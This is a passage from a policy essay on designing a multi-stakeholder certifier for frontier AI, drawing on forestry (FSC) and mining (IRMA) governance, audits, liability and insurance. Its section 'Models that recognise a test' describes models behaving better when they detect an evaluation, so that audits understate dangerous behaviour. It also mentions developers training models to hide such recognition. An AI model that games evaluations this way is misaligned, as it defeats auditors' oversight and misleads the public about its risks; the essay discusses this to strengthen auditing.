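| Developers share a chamber with 20 deployers and 5 insurers | 15 of the 30 members, so at least ten besides the developers |
| Deployers and insurers form a fourth chamber | Three developers |
| Two thirds of the total vote, with no majority needed in each of the three chambers | Three developers, plus more than a fifth of the other two chambers' vote |
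| The other two chambers can override a veto, and the two-thirds test, if each votes at least 75 per cent in favour | Three developers, plus more than a quarter of either of the other chambers |

Giving deployers and insurers a fourth chamber would not change the developers' veto. Putting them in the developers' chamber would remove it, provided the deployers vote independently. Some might not, because several large cloud companies that sell AI services also build models or invest in companies that do. The certifier would have to count each corporate group as one member and ask members about their investments as well as their parent companies.

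An override could also work against the people it is meant to help. If it applied to every chamber, four of the five developers and three quarters of the researchers could pass a standard that every union and consumer group opposed. Such an alliance is plausible because many safety researchers depend on developers for jobs, grants or access to models. A safer rule would let the other chambers override the developers but no one else. Developers could fairly call that unequal, but FSC also began with unequal voting shares.

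Developers could also respond to an override by leaving. If three of the five resigned, either of the remaining two could veto a standard alone, because one vote out of two is not a majority. A chamber should therefore keep its veto only while it has some minimum number of members, perhaps ten separate corporate groups.

### Six sectors in mining

The Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance (IRMA), which a coalition of companies, unions and campaign groups created in 2006, divides power among more groups than FSC does. Its board has two voting directors from each of six sectors: mining companies, companies that buy minerals, investors, non-governmental organisations, organised labour, and affected communities. BlueGreen Alliance's *Engaging with the Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance* (2026) describes the arrangement favourably, but the United Steelworkers, a founder of the alliance,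 also helped to found IRMA and sits on its board.

The directors try to reach consensus. If they have to vote, two "no" votes from the same sector veto the proposal. Those two votes are a sixth of the twelve-member board's total, the same share that half a chamber holds in FSC. Unlike an evenly split chamber in FSC, though, a split sector in IRMA cannot block a proposal.

IRMA's rule for empty seats would be risky for an AI certifier. Under guidance from IRMA (2025), a sector with one vacant seat can veto a decision with a single "no" vote, and the board cannot vote if both of a sector's seats are vacant. Developers could stop an AI certifier from making decisions by resigning both of their seats and refusing to fill them. FSC handles absence better because its second ballots have no quorum.

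IRMA's way of picking directors would also cause trouble in an AI certifier. A sector with more than five members elects one of its two directors and the board selects the other, but the board selects both for a sector with five or fewer. If the developers' sector had only five members, they would elect no director, and the unions and campaigners on the board would help choose the people who represented them. Developers would be unlikely to accept this.

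Two AI companies have joined the Initiative for Responsible Mining Assurance (IRMA) as buyers of minerals. Google is a member, and Microsoft holds one of the purchasers' seats on the board, according to IRMA's *Board*. Both have accepted a system in which two trade unionists can veto a rule, though the rules bind the mines, not the buyers. The board also includes a past chair of FSC Canada as a non-voting member.

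An AI certifier with IRMA's structure might give one sector each to developers, deployers, insurers and investors, safety researchers, workers, and other affected people. Unions would no longer have to share a chamber with consumer groups, whose members may like cheap automation. But each of the six sectors would have a veto, and IRMA has been slow. It published its first standard in 2018, twelve years after its creation, and in 2025 was consulting on the second draft of a revision it had begun in 2023. By May 2026, 27 mines were in its audit process.

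IRMA also grades mines, from a level called Transparency through IRMA 50 and IRMA 75 to IRMA 100. Grades give a company a reason to join before it can meet every requirement. They would work well for rules on record-keeping or openness, but poorly for rules on dangerous capabilities. A model that met three quarters of the requirements might still give detailed help to somebody making a weapon, so a few requirements would have to be pass or fail.

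### Who could refuse, and who could vote

Under FSC's standards, a community can refuse logging on its land whether or not it has a vote. This works because the land has boundaries and people can find out who has a claim to it. A frontier model's effects have no such boundaries. If any affected group could refuse on everyone's behalf, no model would get a certificate. A group that could refuse only for itself would still be exposed to harms such as a cyberattack by a stranger using the model.

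Some uses of AI do affect an identifiable group. A data centre on Indigenous land is the closest match to forestry, and the right to free, prior and informed consent could apply there almost unchanged. Rainforest Alliance's *Trust in the Age of AI* supports holding data centres, energy systems and mining to the same environmental accountability as the supply chains the organisation certifies.

IRMA's standard offers a model for giving a right of consent to people who are not Indigenous. A new mine needs broad community support, shown through a local democratic process such as a referendum, after consultation and without coercion. Similarly, a certificate for software that schedules and monitors warehouse staff could require the staff's elected representatives to agree before an employer switched it on. The right would apply to a product in a particular setting, not to the underlying AI model.

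In decisions about the model itself, affected people would have a say only through their chamber's vote, so who casts it matters more than in forestry. Unions have members and elected leaders, but many rights groups have neither, and some may take money from the AI industry. FSC's admission rules do not limit income from industry, but an AI certifier could cap it, for instance at 10 per cent of an organisation's budget. Most people affected by AI belong to no organisation that would apply for membership, so the certifier could also give part of the chamber's vote to people chosen by lot, as juries are.

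*Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the British government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, recommends involving consumers and affected users from a scheme's design onwards. It suggests working partly through advocacy groups and professionals such as doctors, whom patients already ask about medical products. This would help with technical subjects, although doctors and patients may disagree about which risks are worth taking.

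Taking part also costs money. If each of the 60 organisations in the affected chamber employed one specialist at $150,000, the total would be $9 million a year, or $1.8 million for each of the five developers. Companies that spend billions of dollars on computing could afford this. IRMA already requires a mining company to pay for experts if a community asks for them and the authorities do not provide them, but the company and the community must agree on which experts to use. If developers instead paid a fixed levy that the affected chamber distributed itself, they would have no say in the choice. The certifier would have to collect the levy several years ahead, or a developer could cut off its critics' funding by leaving the scheme.

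### Models that change faster than the rules

FSC's members hold an assembly about every three years. A developer that replaced its main model every four months would do so about nine times between assemblies.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. They propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when these no longer hold. Auditors would also review again after a major release or a serious incident.

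Chambers could cope with this pace if they set the objectives and left the tests to a standing technical panel. For example, members might decide that a certified model must not give substantial help to anyone building a biological weapon, and the panel would write the test questions and replace them every few months. The British unit drew a similar lesson from cybersecurity, where more detailed certificates generally go out of date sooner. IRMA also allows urgent changes. According to its *Standard-Setting Public System Report* (2023), IRMA reviews its standard at least every five years, but it reconvened the committee on mine waste soon after a disaster at a Brazilian waste facility in January 2019.

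A panel like this would soon hold much of the certifier's power, just as the few people who draft European AI standards have a lot of influence. Each chamber should therefore appoint a third of the panel and be able to put any of its decisions to a vote. Until the vote, the stricter version of the disputed test should apply, so that nobody gains from delay.

### Secret evidence and scarce auditors

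Members who vote on standards need to know whether the standards work, but they don't need to see every model's test results. Much of the evidence would be confidential. Brundage and colleagues suggest that part of the audit team could study the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Company boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary.

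Each chamber could nominate one expert to read the unredacted report and tell the chamber's members whether the summary was fair. The developers' nominee would not be allowed to work for a competitor of the company under audit. Three readers with different loyalties would be useful because experts may interpret the same evidence differently.

These people would be hard to find. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024), in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, report that demand for AI auditors far exceeds supply. They also warn that the organisations that train and license auditors may compete by lowering their requirements, and want governments to set minimum requirements. A chambered certifier would make the shortage worse, since it would need the same experts on its panel, in its researchers' chamber and as readers of confidential reports. It should also bar the people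 who write a test from conducting the audit, and that rule would reduce the supply further.

Auditors could be assigned at random, as in Gujarat, even if there were only a few of them. With three competent firms, a developer would have a one in three chance of drawing the same firm again each year, and could not raise that chance by rewarding a lenient auditor.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may respond differently in a test, whereas trees do not change when an auditor arrives. Some models have shown signs of recognising that they are being evaluated, for example in their written reasoning. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results are a poor guide to how it behaves in ordinary use.

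Suppose a standard allows dangerous advice in 2 per cent of conversations, and a model gives it in 5 per cent of ordinary ones. The model recognises 80 per cent of the test conversations as tests and gives no dangerous advice in those. The auditor therefore measures a rate of 1 per cent, and the model passes. Running ten times as many tests would not correct the error, because the model would still recognise 80 per cent of them.

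An auditor who knew which tests the model had recognised could look at the others separately and find the true rate of 5 per cent. This is a good reason to give auditors access to a model's raw reasoning, as OpenAI did when METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. But a model may recognise a test without leaving any sign of it. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence. They contain private conversations, so the auditor might need a tool that counts dangerous replies without displaying the text.

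Dividing votes among chambers cannot make a misleading test accurate, but members could decide what to do when results are in doubt. They might refuse a certificate if a model showed signs of recognising more than a certain share of its tests. Developers would object that this penalised more capable models, and it might also encourage them to train models not to mention that they had recognised a test. A safer rule would be to publish how often the model showed these signs and limit how long the certificate lasts.

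Certification may eventually stop working. Cihon and colleagues suggest that people might be unable to correct an AI system that equalled or exceeded human intelligence in many fields, even if certification revealed a problem. They see a role for certifying such a system only during development, while people are still in control.

### Why a developer would join

Almost every electrical appliance in the United States carries a safety label, while most sustainability labels remain rare. The National Academies attribute the difference to the fact that an unsafe appliance harms its buyer, whereas a badly managed forest mostly harms other people. AI can do both kinds of harm. A hospital that buys an unreliable diagnostic model suffers for it and might look for a label. It has much less reason to pay extra for a model that will not help a stranger design a pathogen. Buyers would therefore support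 a certificate for reliability more readily than one for catastrophic risk.

#### Liability

Dean Ball, a policy researcher then also a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, proposed protection from lawsuits as the reward for certification. A developer that opted into private certification would not be liable when customers misused its models (Ball 2025). Hyperdimensional's *Putting Private Governance into Action*, which defends the plan, adds that a developer could withdraw at any time but would then lose the shield. These terms make joining attractive, but a developer could join while the standards were mild and leave when they became strict.

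California dropped its liability shield partly because it would have left injured people without a remedy. Chambers would partly answer this objection, since groups representing possible victims could veto the standard a company must meet to be protected, but an injured person would still lose the right to sue through a vote by other people. Connecticut has chosen a milder incentive in a pilot scheme under which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. Their certificates would help a company in court but not shield it completely.

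#### Insurance

The Connecticut example comes from the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which argues for requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, while a lenient auditor may gain clients. Suppose a developer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of having to pay $1 billion in damages. The insurer then needs a premium of at least $10 million. If a certificate convinces the insurer that the chance is only half as large, the premium can fall by $5 million, and a certificate that costs $3 million pays for itself.

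Insurers would need much better information than they have, and a certifier could supply it. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards that customers describe exist. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such information.

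Insurance is weakest against the largest disasters. If a policy pays at most $1 billion, a $500 billion accident costs the insurer no more than a $1 billion one, so the premium gives the developer no reason to prevent the larger accident. Insurers may also settle for paperwork. An author at an AI insurance company, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, asks whether outside verification will turn into box-ticking.

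#### Procurement and law

The Certification Working Group expects most from large buyers, especially governments. A department could announce a date from which it would favour certified systems, and even informal notice a year or more ahead would encourage firms to invest in certification. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) adds that audits help buyers check a seller's claims and give investors more confidence. British timber purchasing shows that pressure from government buyers can work, since PEFC and SFI changed their rules within a year to satisfy the government. But a government's choice affects only what it buys, so a developer could have one model certified for official use and sell others without a certificate.

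A legal requirement would cover developers that wanted no government contracts and could bear their own losses. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors. A law of this kind could accept the chambered certifier's standard as one way to comply, much as the EU does with CEN and CENELEC standards. Developers could then no longer escape all obligations by resigning from the certifier, so it would be practical to override their veto.

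The law would also need a deadline for agreeing on a standard. Without one, three developers could delay their own legal obligations by refusing to agree. If the chambers missed the deadline, the government should be able to impose its own standard.

### A regulator or experts instead

A government with that power might not need the chambers. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) supports the FRONTIER Act by comparing AI developers with makers of aircraft and drugs, who do not have the final say on whether their products are ready. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (Washington Examiner) argues that catastrophic risks are too serious for voluntary checks. It proposes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation decide what risk is acceptable, together with the White House science office, national security agencies and outside experts.

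An elected government has a better claim to speak for the public than 60 organisations that applied to join a certifier, and it can compel a developer to cooperate. But the advisers on that list include no unions or consumer groups. A government's view of acceptable risk may also change at the next election, and its licence may mean little abroad, whereas FSC's members come from about 90 countries. A government could keep the final decision, as the Certification Working Group wants, but be required to publish its reasons whenever it departed from a standard the chambers had agreed.

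Supporters of a regulator may also suspect that developers would use a private certifier to prevent regulation. In 2022, Auld, Casovan and colleagues distinguished between private schemes that try to keep the state from regulating, push it to adopt particular rules, or inspire it to think differently. They found that work on ethical standards for AI was mostly of the second kind, but expected more of the other two to appear. If the government could replace the certifier's standard, the certifier would be of little use to developers who wanted to prevent regulation.

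Brundage and colleagues would rely on expertise and independence instead of chambers. They propose a non-profit body, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would approve its standards. Developers could not shop around for a favourable auditor, and people who moved between AI companies and audit firms would have to wait before working on certain jobs. A natural objection to a chambered certifier is that a trade union's vote cannot settle whether a safeguard works, because that is a question of fact.

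This is right about testing but not about choosing the pass mark. Faveri and colleagues ask whether an AI system should pass at 50, 80 or 81 per cent. An expert can establish that a medical chatbot gives harmful advice in one conversation out of 1,000. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on what care patients would otherwise get and whom the mistakes harm, and patients have a fair claim to a say in both. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge a company against the law, industry best practice and the company's own policies. Where the law set no limit, the industry would largely be choosing its own pass mark.

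The best precedents for leaving safety to industry experts are probably aviation and nuclear power. Simpson, Ortega and Trager find in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that industry groups have been key to making both safer. Airlines and reactor operators have a strong reason to police one another, because an accident at one company frightens the customers of all of them. AI developers might have a similar reason to prevent disasters that people could trace to a model. They have no such reason to prevent harms that cost the industry nothing, such as translators losing their jobs.
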